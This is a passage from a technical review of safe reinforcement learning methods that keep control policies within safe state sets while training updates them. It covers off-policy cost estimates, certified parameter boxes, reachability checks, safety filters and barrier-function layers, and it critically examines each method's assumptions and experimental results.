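The paper also varied the batch size from 10 to 400 episodes per update. Larger batches gave faster convergence and steadier estimates. Fewer than 0.4% of policies counted as unsafe with 10 episodes per update, and none did with 400.

The figure for 10 episodes is hard to interpret, because a batch that small can easily miss violations. Suppose a policy enters an obstacle in one episode out of 20. Its true expected cost is above zero, so it violates the constraint. But a batch of 10 episodes has a 60% chance of containing no such episode, in which case the policy counts as safe. With 400 episodes, the chance is about one in a billion. Testing each policy on a large separate batch would have shown whether the small batches missed violations. Such a test takes little compute in a simulator, but the paper doesn't describe one.

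### Reusing old episodes

RL-SGF is on-policy, which means that it estimates C only from episodes of the current policy and then discards them. In October 2025 Mestres and colleagues published an off-policy extension, RSGF-RL, that can also use episodes from earlier policies or from recorded data. An episode that came from another policy ζ enters the average with the importance weight

w = ∏ₜ π(uₜ | sₜ) / ζ(uₜ | sₜ),

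a product over all T + 1 steps. If the current policy would make a certain collision twice as likely as ζ did, a recorded collision of that kind counts double. The probabilities of the physical transitions appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel, so the weight requires no model.

The weight w can be very large because it is a product of many factors. Mestres and colleagues assume that every policy gives every action a probability above some ν > 0, so each factor is below 1/ν and w is below 1/νᵀ⁺¹. For ν = 0.1 and T = 50, that cap is 10⁵¹. The tail bound uses the square of the cap, so it requires 10¹⁰² old episodes to replace one fresh episode. *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Hao and colleagues, 2022) notes that the actual variance of importance sampling, not just the bound, grows exponentially with episode length.

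Old policies that are close to the current one do much better. If log π changes by at most ℓ times the distance between two sets of parameters, the weight satisfies

w ≤ exp( (T + 1) · ℓ · ‖θ − θ′‖ ).

For T = 50, the cap is 1.7 when ℓ‖θ − θ′‖ is 0.01 and 164 when it is 0.1. The cap still grows exponentially with T, and for T = 1,000 it is 22,000 even when ℓ‖θ − θ′‖ is 0.01. Longer episodes therefore need proportionally closer policies to keep the cap the same.

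Adding old episodes can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the algorithm has N fresh episodes and adds N old ones with weights as large as w. The bound improves only if (1 + w²)/4 < 1, or w < √3. For T = 50, this requires ℓ‖θ − θ′‖ to be less than about 0.011.

Ying and colleagues stress that the estimates are unbiased only if the policy being evaluated is independent of the episodes. Training breaks this independence because it uses the episodes to choose the policy. They prove that after even one small gradient step on a set of stored episodes, those episodes on average overestimate the new policy's return. In the worst case, the estimate can be arbitrarily high while the true return is close to zero. Collecting more episodes does not by itself remove the bias.

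An update that lowers the estimated cost on a batch partly fits the sampling error in that batch, so the same batch will tend to make the new policy look safer than it is. Mestres and colleagues treat θ as fixed when they prove that their estimates are unbiased. Their proof therefore covers recorded data that were not used to choose θ, but not the batch used for the latest update.

### The experiments with RSGF-RL

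Mestres and colleagues compared RSGF-RL with CPO and the on-policy version on two tasks, with five seeds each. They present the results as curves rather than final numbers.

The first task is again navigation, in a square whose obstacles imitate a floor plan. Every algorithm made 1,500 updates and collected 100 episodes for each. RSGF-RL also reused the 100 episodes from the preceding policy. RSGF-RL and its on-policy version both earned more reward than CPO, and every algorithm either stayed safe, as judged by the estimated cost, or recovered from an unsafe start. With its ordinary importance weights, RSGF-RL learned about as fast as the on-policy version, so reusing episodes brought no visible benefit.

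It learned much faster once the weights were clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes most of the variance but biases the estimates, so the safety theorem doesn't cover the version with the best results. If the limits apply to the weight of a whole episode, as seems likely, an accident that the new policy makes ten times as probable counts only 1.2 times as much. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* names biased estimates of cumulative cost as one of two causes of constraint violations in off-policy methods.

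The second task is to balance a pole on a cart without letting the cart pass a wall half a unit from the centre. Episodes last 200 steps, with γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, so the highest possible return is 126.61. Each of the 300 iterations collected 30 episodes. RSGF-RL split them into two batches of 15 and made one update with each, so the data for the second update came from the policy as it was before the first. All the algorithms kept the estimated cost below zero. Both versions of the new method again did better than CPO, and clipping again helped a great deal.

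Splitting the batch is sounder than reusing the previous one. The second batch was not used in the first update, so there is no reuse bias, and the two policies are only one short step apart. Given the value of C, the episode bound still requires about 15 million episodes per update for a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, whereas the experiment used 15 episodes.

The constraint is also loose. A step past the wall has a cost of 0.9, while a step at the centre of the track has a cost of about −0.04. A policy could therefore let the cart spend about five steps of every episode beyond the wall and still count as safe, if the cart stayed at the centre the rest of the time.

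## Certifying a set of policies before training continues

Training under a linearised update constraint needs new estimates of the cost and its gradient at every update, and each estimate can be wrong. An alternative is to prove once, before training continues, that every policy in some region of parameter space is safe. Any update that ends inside the region is then acceptable.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines a locally invariant domain as a connected set of parameters that contains the current θ and in which every member meets a stated requirement. If training moves each update that would leave the domain back to the nearest point inside it, the domain is forward invariant under the update dynamics, whatever the data and the learning algorithm. The current θ alone is a valid domain, but it permits no learning, so the aim is to find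 a large one.

### Labelling unsafe actions

Anisimov and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning in SafeAdapt, where a policy that has learned one task safely must learn another without losing the behavior that made it safe. They label a state-action pair unsafe if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe next state, and safe otherwise. A state with at least one unsafe action is safety-critical, and a policy counts as safe if its most probable action in every safety-critical state is labeled safe.

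One test problem is Frozen Lake, a grid world in which an agent has to cross ice without falling into holes. Someone with the map can simply label every move towards a neighbouring hole as unsafe. This labelling requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

The labels cover only the next step, so SafeAdapt also assumes that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action. From any state that is not unsafe, some action is then certain to lead to another such state. These states therefore form a controlled-invariant set, which is forward invariant under every policy that counts as safe.

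The assumption fails for the braking car if only collisions count as unsafe, because a fast car close to the wall can't avoid one. The labels would have to mark as unsafe every action that takes the car out of the set v² ≤ 2bx. So for systems with momentum, SafeAdapt needs a known controlled-invariant set before it can start, as a safety filter does. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which is a safety filter built from an abstract model of the system.

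### The softmax threshold

A gradient method cannot directly optimize whether the most probable action is safe, because the answer is either yes or no and does not change smoothly with the network's parameters. SafeAdapt instead uses the total probability p of the safe actions, which does change smoothly. The network gives each action a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function makes the action's probability proportional to e^(z/τ). A lower temperature τ concentrates more of the probability on the highest-scoring action.

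Suppose a state has M safe actions and p is greater than M/(1 + M). The average probability of a safe action is then above 1/(1 + M), so the most probable safe action also has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action overall must be safe.

With three safe actions, the threshold is 3/4 = 0.75, and it can't be any lower. If three safe actions have probability 0.24 each and one unsafe action has 0.28, then p is 0.72, but the most probable action is unsafe. SafeAdapt applies the threshold for the largest M to all states, so a state with a single safe action also has to reach 0.75, although 0.5 would be enough.

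Passing the threshold is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Anisimov and colleagues give the example of one safe action with probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones with probability 0.1875 each. The policy is safe in this case, even though p is 0.25, below the required 0.5.

Below the threshold, raising p can make a policy unsafe. In another of their examples, two safe actions have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15, and the unsafe action has 0.40. If the safe actions change to 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe action to 0.39, p rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the most probable. Training therefore has to enforce the threshold rather than only reward a high p.

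### Interval bounds over the weights

The region in SafeAdapt is a box around the safe policy, in which each weight θᵢ may move up to αᵢ in either direction. Even a small box contains infinitely many policies, but interval bound propagation covers them all in one pass through the network by computing with intervals instead of single numbers.

For example, in a network with one hidden unit and an input of 1, a hidden weight of 1 ± 0.1 gives a hidden value h between 0.9 and 1.1. The safe action's logit is h times a weight of 2 ± 0.2, so it is at least 0.9 · 1.8 = 1.62. The unsafe action's logit is h times a weight of 1 ± 0.2, so it is at most 1.1 · 1.2 = 1.32. In the worst case, with τ = 1, the safe action has probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.30)) ≈ 0.57. This is above 0.5, the threshold for one safe action, so every policy in the box chooses safely in this state.

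The bounds are valid but loose. The calculation used h = 0.9 for one logit and h = 1.1 for the other, although both logits share the same h. The true difference is at least 0.9 · (1.8 − 1.2) = 0.54, while the intervals guarantee only 0.30. If all three half-widths double, the intervals put the safe logit as low as 1.28 and the unsafe one as high as 1.68, so the check fails. The box is still safe, though, because the true difference is at least 0.8 · (1.6 − 1.4) = 0.16. The bounds loosen as the network gets deeper, which shrinks the region that SafeAdapt can certify. Tighter methods exist but take more computation.

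### The largest certified box

SafeAdapt looks for the half-widths that solve

maximise Σ log αᵢ, subject to worst-case p ≥ the threshold in every safety-critical state.

The volume of the box is the product of its widths, so maximising the sum of their logarithms maximises the volume. The search alternates between gradient steps on the half-widths and on a multiplier for the constraint. It may not find the largest box, but this doesn't affect safety as long as the final box passes the check.

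If one region contains another, its best policy for the new task is at least as good as the smaller region's. But when two boxes differ in shape, usually neither contains the other. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that the largest region may extend mainly in directions that don't help with the new task. They propose fixing the weights that matter most to the old task, or using a small sample of data from the new task to find useful directions. SafeAdapt's theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy that does well on either task.

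### Clipping after each update

Training on the new task can use any algorithm. After each update, SafeAdapt clips every weight to its permitted interval:

θᵢ ← min( max(θᵢ, θᵢ⁰ − αᵢ), θᵢ⁰ + αᵢ ),

where θ⁰ is the original safe policy.

The interval bounds hold at every point of the box, so an update can move θ between any two points in it, and no Lipschitz constant limits the step. The certificate does not depend on the gradient of a cost function at the current θ, so it has no linearisation error. It also remains valid with momentum or Adam, because clipping is applied after them.

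The certificate has no sampling error because it relies on a complete list of safety-critical states and their labels rather than on sampled episodes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work without such a list. They limit a model's average error over a data distribution, which they have to estimate from a finite sample, so their guarantee has some probability of failure. That probability applies to the certificate as a whole and does not accumulate over the updates made inside the region.

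All policies in SafeAdapt's box keep the same set of states forward invariant, so updating the policy in the middle of an episode is also safe. To extend the method to a sequence of tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a box for each task and keep training inside the intersection. This intersection is also a box, so clipping still works, but each new task can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

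SafeAdapt computes its box once, but the proof doesn't rule out computing another around a later policy, since every policy in the first box also passes the threshold. The policy could then move further from its starting point during training, though each new box would require another search.

### Results in two grid worlds

In the Frozen Lake experiment, the new task moves the holes. The second environment, Poisoned Apple, rewards an agent for collecting safe apples and penalises it for collecting poisoned ones. Its new task moves the apples. Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. All three methods used PPO, a standard algorithm, and ten random seeds.

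| Environment | Method | Safe choices in critical states, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
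| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, unconstrained fine-tuning chose a safe action in 88% of the critical states, yet on the old map the policies from nine of the ten seeds fell into a hole and none reached the goal. A single wrong choice on the usual route can make every episode fail. SafeAdapt avoided these failures without performing worse on the new task. However, the problem is made easier by the network's input, which identifies the task and so lets the network learn different moves for the same cell.

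The Poisoned Apple input contains no such marker. Every episode was safe under every method, so the unsafe choices must have been in states that the policies did not reach from the usual start. The certificate would matter if an episode began somewhere unusual. It protects safety but does not preserve performance on the old task, where the original policy earned 1.96 and SafeAdapt's adapted policy earned 0.91, the same as with unconstrained fine-tuning.

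The paper reports only one penalty strength for EWC. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, perhaps while reducing performance on the new task, but it still would not have guaranteed safety.

Anisimov and colleagues also tested a different Frozen Lake layout at three sizes, with the same network and training settings. SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old task at every size, whereas unconstrained fine-tuning chose unsafe actions in about half of the critical states. SafeAdapt's reward on the new task was 1.00 on the 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 grids but 0.88 on the 8 × 8 grid, where both other methods still earned 1.00. Each episode scores either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.88 fits seven successes in eight runs, not the ten runs that the paper states. One failed run is weak evidence that reward falls on larger grids, though a fall would be unsurprising because the policies in the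 box have to be safe in more states at once.

### Exploration, new hazards and continuous states

SafeAdapt's certificate covers only the most probable action in each state, so every policy in the training run is safe to deploy greedily, but the exploratory episodes that produce the next policy are not safe. PPO learns by sampling actions from the softmax probabilities, and a policy that just passes the 0.75 threshold at τ = 1 may still choose an unsafe action nearly a quarter of the time. Over ten visits to such states, the chance of at least one unsafe action is up to 94%. If the check uses a temperature below 1, it overstates the probability that PPO samples a safe action, so the risk can be higher still.

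The certificate also applies only to the old task. While the agent learns the new Frozen Lake map, it can fall into any of the new holes. If a new task changed only the goal, and not the hazards or the physics, the labels would carry over and the certificate would also cover greedy behaviour on that task.

The method also requires a safe policy to start from. In the experiments, Anisimov and colleagues trained a policy on the old task in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it on the labelled states until its action was safe in all of them. The method does not protect a machine during this stage.

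Finally, the complete list of states requires finitely many states and actions. Even a fine grid of distances and speeds for the car would leave the states between grid points unchecked, and each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work.

### Training until a check passes

Chung and Kousik (2025) handle continuous states in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*. They compute exactly where the controller sends a whole set of states in one time step and check whether the result lies inside the original set. If it does, the set is forward invariant.

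A hybrid zonotope describes a set using some coefficients that range from −1 to 1 and others that are either −1 or 1. The two-valued coefficients let it represent nonconvex sets. They also let it represent a ReLU network exactly, with one two-valued coefficient per unit to select which of the unit's two slopes applies.

The check also produces a training signal. Chung and Kousik scale the starting set by a factor r and find the smallest r at which its image touches the unsafe region, meaning everything outside the safe set. If this r is below 1, the image of even a shrunken starting set touches the unsafe region, so training tries to raise r above 1. Computing r exactly is a mixed-integer problem. Its solution may not change when the weights change slightly, so they compute the gradient from a smoothed version without the integer requirement. The exact check runs every five iterations, and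 training stops as soon as it passes.

One test used a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets, much like the car. The safe set was not convex, and the controller had a single hidden layer of three units. Training started from a deliberately bad controller and reached one that made the set forward invariant after 625 iterations, in under 13 seconds. In a separate test on a simpler problem, the method handled networks of up to 240 units, at about 12 seconds per iteration.

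Only the last controller has a guarantee. More than 120 checks had failed before it, and none of the controllers from those iterations should run on a real machine. Further training would also void the guarantee. An engineer could keep the verified controller on the machine while training a copy, and replace it only when the copy passes the check, but this requires already having a verified controller.

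The method needs an accurate model, which is linear in this example. It also cannot determine whether a solution exists, so a long run of failed checks may mean that training needs more time or that no controller of that size can succeed. Chung and Kousik also found that training did not reach a safe controller with plain gradient descent or with too high a learning rate.

### A learning rule that preserves safe policies

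Clipping and repeated checks impose safety on a learning algorithm from outside. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain assumptions, a learning rule can by itself keep a set of safe policies forward invariant.

The controller learns an action-value function q(s, a, d), which estimates how well things will go after action a in state s if an adversary applies the disturbance d. It has no separate policy network. In each state it chooses the action with the highest worst-case value, and this greedy policy changes as q changes. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate a fraction of the way towards a target that combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the next state.

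Rao and colleagues learn a second function y alongside q. It estimates the safety of the current greedy policy and is negative where the policy is heading for failure. The target for q is

(1 − γ) min(r, g) + γ min( r + E[V(s′)], y ),

where g is the safety margin of the current state, which is negative in failure states, and V(s′) is the worst-case value of the best action in the next state. Because y caps the second term, an action that leads to failure gets a low value however much reward it promises.

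They then define the safe configuration set, a set of functions q, using the viability kernel, the largest controlled-invariant set of states that avoids failure. At any state in the kernel, if an action keeps the system in the kernel against every disturbance, q must be at least 0 for every disturbance. If an action can lead out of the kernel, q must be at most −κ, with κ > 0, for one chosen disturbance that can push the system out. The worst-case value of every safe action is then higher than that of every unsafe one, so the greedy policy never leaves the kernel.

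These conditions limit each entry of q separately, so the set is a box like SafeAdapt's, but unbounded. The algorithm has no access to the box's limits and never clips q to them.

To see why q stays inside, suppose that it breaks the conditions by at most ε.

- For a safe action, the next state is in the kernel, where some action has a worst-case value of at least −ε. Rewards are never negative here, and neither is y for a safe action, so the target is at least −γε.
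- For an unsafe action, the target is at most (1 − γ)R + γy, where R is the largest possible reward. This is at most −κ if y is low enough.

The target therefore violates the conditions by at most γε. Since learning moves q towards the target, the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t). If the violation starts at zero, it stays at zero, so the set is forward invariant.

### What the proof assumes about the safety estimate

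The result holds for finitely many states, actions and disturbances, with a separate table entry for each combination. The starting q must be in the set or, for the exponential return, within a distance ε₀ < κ/2 of it. The safety estimate y must also update much faster than q, so that it settles before q changes appreciably.

The most demanding assumption is that y, once settled, is below some fixed negative number for every unsafe action at its chosen disturbance. Multiplying the margin g by a large enough constant then makes y as low as the proof requires. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and κ = 0.1, y must be at most −0.11, so if the unscaled estimates are all below −0.01, a factor of about 11 is enough. Rao and colleagues explain that they have to assume this because an unsafe action leads out of the kernel, and the conditions on q don't cover the states there.

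The assumption can fail in ordinary systems, and the theorem does not cover the cases where it does. One cause is that γ discounts the future. Suppose the margin is 1 until a crash becomes visible n steps later, and −1 from then on. The formula then gives a safety value of 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 this is positive from n = 69 onwards, so an action that makes a crash 100 steps later unavoidable looks safe. Averaging over random outcomes causes a similar problem. If an action has a 1% chance of leading out of the kernel and otherwise leads to a very safe state, its safety value may well be positive.

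### Why noisy updates can still leave the set

Real learning uses sampled targets. The theorem is about the averaged dynamics, in which each sampled target gives way to its average and q moves continuously. (The greedy policy jumps when two actions tie, so q may then have several possible velocities, and the theorem covers them all.)

A single bad sample can take q out of the set. Suppose κ = 0.1, a safe action has value 0, and an unsafe one has value −0.1. The average target for the safe action is 0, but one sampled target is −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the safe action's value drops to −0.15, and the greedy policy chooses the unsafe action until later samples correct the error.

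Such jumps get smaller as the step size shrinks, and Rao and colleagues prove that the noisy updates follow the averaged dynamics more and more closely as training continues. This result gives no bound for any particular update. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the updates eventually settle within ε₀ of the safe configuration set, but a run of bad samples early in training might prevent that.

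The main analysis also does not guarantee safe exploration. It updates every table entry at each iteration, including those for unsafe actions, so the learner needs samples of what those actions do. Rao and colleagues state that safety throughout training would also require a safe start and a safe way to explore, and that they assume neither.

They also acknowledge that strict invariance no longer holds when neural networks replace the tables. They tested their neural version on 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary disturbing the robot, using five training seeds and 300 evaluation episodes per seed. The average safety cost per episode rounded to 0.00 on seven tasks and was at most 0.03 on the other four. These evaluations were run after training, so they don't test whether the policies stayed safe from one update to the next.

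## Safety filters and policy classes that are safe for any parameters

SafeAdapt confines the policy parameters θ to a certified box. A safety filter instead leaves the parameters unrestricted and corrects the network's actions. The safe set of states can then stay forward invariant however training changes θ, but the filter has to predict how the machine will move.

### A filter for the braking car

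For the car, the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −αh with h = 2bx − v² requires braking of at least b − αh/(2v). The filter therefore applies

u = max( π(s, θ), b − αh/(2v) ).

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall at 12 m/s, with b = 8 and α = 1. Then h = 160 − 144 = 16, and the car must brake at 8 − 16/24 ≈ 7.33 m/s² or more (an acceleration of −7.33 m/s² or below). If the network outputs braking at 8 m/s², the filter does not change it, but if the network outputs coasting, the filter replaces it with braking at 7.33 m/s². Inside the safe set h is never negative, so the filter never requires more than the 8 m/s² that the brakes can supply.

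The rule is this simple because u enters the car's equation of motion linearly. Many vehicles and robots share this property. Their equations have the form ṡ = f₀(s) + G(s)u, which control engineers call control-affine, and the chain rule gives

ḣ = ∇h(s) · f₀(s) + ∇h(s) · G(s)u.

At the current state, everything in the barrier condition except the action u is fixed, so the condition is a linear inequality in u. Limits on each input add more linear inequalities, and the permitted actions form a polytope. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual filter, which solves a small quadratic program at every time step to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

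The filter applies FISAR's projection to the action instead of the parameter update. It needs only the network's output at the current state, so it avoids the nonlinear conditions on θ that Sun and colleagues objected to. But it has to keep running for as long as the machine does.

### Updates while the car is moving

Between two updates the filtered car satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh. An update can make the braking jump, but the distance and the speed can't jump, so h doesn't either. The bound therefore carries over from each policy to the next, and

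h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

holds for the whole run. The argument doesn't depend on the learning rate, the learning algorithm or any estimate of cost. Exploration noise is harmless too, provided that the filter acts after the noise is added.

In an earlier example, the car crashed because a gentle policy took control when the car was 10 metres from the wall and moving at 12 m/s. With the filter, the gentle policy still proposes braking at 4 m/s², but the car brakes at 7.33 m/s² at first and stops about 20 centimetres short of the wall.

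### Backup policies

For most machines, nobody can write down a large controlled-invariant set like the car's. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) starts instead from a backup policy and a small backup set that this policy keeps forward invariant. Such a pair is easier to find, and an engineer can usually construct one around a resting position.

RLBUS (reinforcement learning backup shield) tests a state by simulating the backup policy from it for T seconds. The state passes if the simulated trajectory obeys the safety rule throughout and ends in the backup set. From any state that passes, the machine could stay safe forever by following the backup policy. Every later state on that trajectory would also pass, so the states that pass form a controlled-invariant set.

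For the car, the backup set could be all positions in front of the wall at zero speed, and the backup policy could be full braking. With T = 2.5 seconds, a state with speed up to 20 m/s passes the test exactly when v² ≤ 2bx. With T = 1 second, every car faster than 8 m/s fails, even on an open road, because it can't reach the backup set in time. If the backup policy brakes at only 4 m/s², only states in the smaller set v² ≤ 8x can pass, however long the simulation runs.

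A cautious backup policy restricts learning unnecessarily. RLBUS trains a neural network as an additional backup policy, rewarding it for a large safety margin along the simulated trajectory. Once a trajectory enters one of the engineer's backup sets, the engineer's policy takes over. An untrained network will mostly fail the simulation, and the filter then relies on the other backup policies, so a bad network can't compromise safety. A good network enlarges the set in which the machine may explore.

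The simulation checks the safety rule only at intervals, so Rabiee and Safari add a margin of half an interval times the safety function's maximum rate of change. They also smooth the minima and maxima in the test to obtain a differentiable barrier function. Well inside the set, a quadratic program corrects the proposed action. Near the edge, the controller blends the corrected action with the backup policies, and beyond a threshold it uses a backup policy alone.

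The test of RLBUS used a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The engineer's backup sets surrounded the upright and horizontal positions. The reward was highest at 0.8 radians from upright, which the barrier built from the two fixed backup policies did not permit. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, repeatedly violated the safety rule without a filter. It had no violations with either the fixed backup policies or RLBUS, and RLBUS earned more reward. After 100 episodes, the learned backup had extended the set to include the highest-reward position. These results are encouraging, but the pendulum has only two state variables and the filter used its exact equation of motion.

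RLBUS trains a task network and a backup network, but only the task network can safely change at any moment. If the machine is in a state where only the backup network can keep it safe, an update that makes that network worse there would leave the machine with no known safe action. RLBUS therefore updates the backup network between episodes, and each new episode must start in a state that passes the test with the updated network.

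### Querying a simulator

RLBUS needs the equation of motion and its derivatives, whereas the method in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) needs only a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action. Zhao, He and colleagues call their method model-free, although an accurate simulator counts as a model for the purposes of the guarantee.

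Their robots move in a plane among round obstacles. The algorithm scores each state with a safety index, in the simplest form

φ = σ + d_min − d − kḋ,

where d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min the smallest allowed distance, σ a margin and k a time that the designer chooses. Here positive values are unsafe. An action passes if the simulated next state has φ ≤ 0 or, when φ is already positive, if φ does not rise. (A stricter version requires φ to fall.)

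When the network's action fails the safety check, the algorithm searches outward from it in several random directions. In each direction, it doubles the step until an action passes, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval to locate the edge of the permitted set. It uses the closest permitted action it finds. If every direction fails, it searches a grid of actions, refining the grid until an action passes.

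The search is useless if no action passes, so Zhao and colleagues derive a rule for choosing k. In this simplest form, k must be at least the top speed divided by the maximum deceleration. When the braking car drives straight at the wall, ḋ = −v, and φ does not increase if u ≥ v/k. At 20 m/s with 8 m/s² of braking, that requires k ≥ 2.5 seconds. Ignoring the margins, the car must then stay at least 2.5v metres from the wall. That is 50 metres at 20 m/s and 25 metres at 10 m/s, while the stopping distances are only 25 and 6.25 metres. The designer needs to know only the top speed and maximum deceleration, but the resulting safe set is much smaller than the largest one possible for the car.

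However, some slack helps the search. On the boundary of the largest set, the car has exactly one safe action, full braking, and a random or grid search can easily miss a single point. The proof that the search ends assumes that the set of permitted actions contains at least a small cube. Zhao and colleagues found that raising k enlarges this set but lowers the reward.

They prove forward invariance for very short time steps and, under further conditions, for longer ones. In a test with time steps of 0.01 seconds, the safety index jumped to a large positive value when the filter checked each action over a step a thousand times shorter, but fell steadily until it was below zero when the filter used the correct step. The proofs also assume that motion is deterministic, that the robot has an action for every combination of acceleration and turning rate within the limits, and that it is never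 critically close to two obstacles at once.

The main experiments used eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym, with five random seeds each. A simple two-input robot had to reach a goal or push a box to it, with one or four obstacles in the way. PPO trained the network whose outputs passed through the filter. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a learned safety layer, which corrects actions using a linear estimate of the next cost. The table gives results relative to PPO without any safety mechanism, and the means are unweighted across tasks.

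| Method | Reward, mean | Reward, range over tasks | Safety cost per episode, range over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.98 | 0.72 to 1.12 | 0.11 to 1.59 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.76 to 1.06 | 0.23 to 1.05 |
| Learned safety layer | 1.03 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.69 to 1.08 |
| PPO with the implicit safe set algorithm | 0.94 | 0.73 to 1.08 | 0 |

The filter prevented every violation during and after training. Zhao and colleagues summarise its reward as 95% ± 9% of that of "state-of-the-art safe DRL methods", meaning the three constrained baselines. The figure relative to plain PPO is almost the same. All three constrained baselines had violations in every task, so none was safe by the experiment's standard. The filter's lowest relative reward was 0.73, in the task of pushing a box past four hazards, where PPO-Lagrangian and CPO did about as badly.

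In an additional test, a four-legged robot with 12 inputs also had no violations and earned more reward than with any baseline. But one search took 0.46 seconds on average, which is far too slow for a walking robot, though the directions can be searched in parallel. The simpler robot's searches averaged 0.08 seconds, and simulation took about 98% of the computing time in its timing test.

The filter queried the same simulator in which the robot moved. It set the simulator to the current state, tried an action and then restored the state, so its predictions had no error. The experiments confirm that the search works, but they don't test how well the guarantee holds on a real robot whose simulator is slightly wrong.

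### Training through the filter

Adding a filter after training can make a good network perform badly. At each moment, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the network proposes, without accounting for later effects, and the network was not trained to allow for this correction. Yang, Chen and colleagues instead make the filter the last layer of the network. The solution of the filter's quadratic program changes smoothly with its inputs almost everywhere, so training can pass gradients through it. The policy is safe for every θ because the filter comes after all the trainable weights.

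*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) also lets the network adjust the barrier condition by multiplying α by a positive factor that depends on what the robot observes. For the car with h = 2bx − v², such a network could learn to brake early in fog and late on a clear road. Any positive factor keeps the same set forward invariant, so the set stays forward invariant while the factor is being trained.

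If the designer instead supplies only the rule x ≥ 0, training moves the boundary of the safe set. Braking appears only in the second derivative of x, so BarrierNet applies the barrier construction twice. The first application requires v ≤ p₁x, where p₁ is trainable, and the second turns this into a limit on u. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, the car is just inside the set for p₁ = 0.4. An update that lowers p₁ to 0.2 puts the car outside, because the speed limit at that distance falls to 10 m/s. Raising p₁ to 0.8 doesn't help either, because a car at the boundary at 20 m/s would then have to brake at 16 m/s². To update such a network mid-episode, the designer has to fix p₁ or limit it.

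### The gauge map

A quadratic program maps many proposals to the same action. If the car must brake at 7.33 m/s² or more, proposals of 0, 3 and 7 all become 7.33. A small change in any of these proposals doesn't change the action, so the gradient through the layer is zero and the network learns nothing from that state.

Yang, Chen and colleagues use the gauge map to avoid this. The network's output w lies in a box in which each component ranges from −1 to 1. The map stretches or shrinks the box, direction by direction, until it fits the polytope of permitted actions exactly:

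u = c + (‖w‖∞ / γ(w)) w.

Here c is a point well inside the polytope, ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any component of w, and γ(w) is the factor by which the polytope must be scaled around c for c + w to lie on its surface. When w = 0, the action is c. Different outputs give different actions, and outputs on the surface of the box give actions on the surface of the polytope.

For the car at 10 metres and 12 m/s, the permitted braking runs from 7.33 to 8 m/s², so outputs of −1, 0 and 1 map to 7.33, 7.67 and 8. At 20 metres and the same speed, the range is 0.67 to 8, and an output of 0 maps to 4.33. The map needs a point c strictly inside the polytope, which a linear program can find. The construction fails on the boundary of the car's safe set, where the range shrinks to a single action and no such point exists.

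The experiments covered one car following another and two aircraft avoiding a collision. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) from five random starting states. Model predictive control, which plans ahead with the full model at every step, serves as a reference.

| Controller | Car following | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a filter | 640 (unsafe) | 712 (unsafe) |
| The same network, filtered after training | 818 | 2,558 |
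| Network trained with the quadratic program as a layer | 258 | 1,901 |
| Network trained with the gauge map | 271 | 2,158 |
| The central action c, without a network | 735 | 3,496 |
| Model predictive control | 269 | 1,347 |

Training through the layer cut the cost by about two thirds in car following and by about a quarter for the quadratic program in the aircraft task. The car-following figure probably overstates the benefit, because the plain network had a high cost even without a filter and may have been poorly trained. The safe layers also made training much slower. An epoch of the car-following task took 11.0 seconds with the quadratic program and 8.3 with the gauge map, compared with 0.03 for the plain network. The gauge map was also faster than the quadratic program in operation.

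These controllers learned by differentiating a known model of the system rather than by trial and error. The safety argument depends only on the last layer, so it would be the same in reinforcement learning.

### A menu of feedback laws

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, from April 2026, removes the filter. At each decision, the network picks one entry from a finite table of feedback gains instead of choosing the quadcopter's thrusts and torques itself. A conventional controller then computes the thrusts from those gains.

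*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* concludes that all the entries keep the same set of states forward invariant, so that even random choices are safe, but its proof doesn't establish this. The proof considers one gain vector k at a time. The tracking error z then follows a stable linear equation, disturbed only by the changing reference path, and for each k there is a matrix P(k) such that

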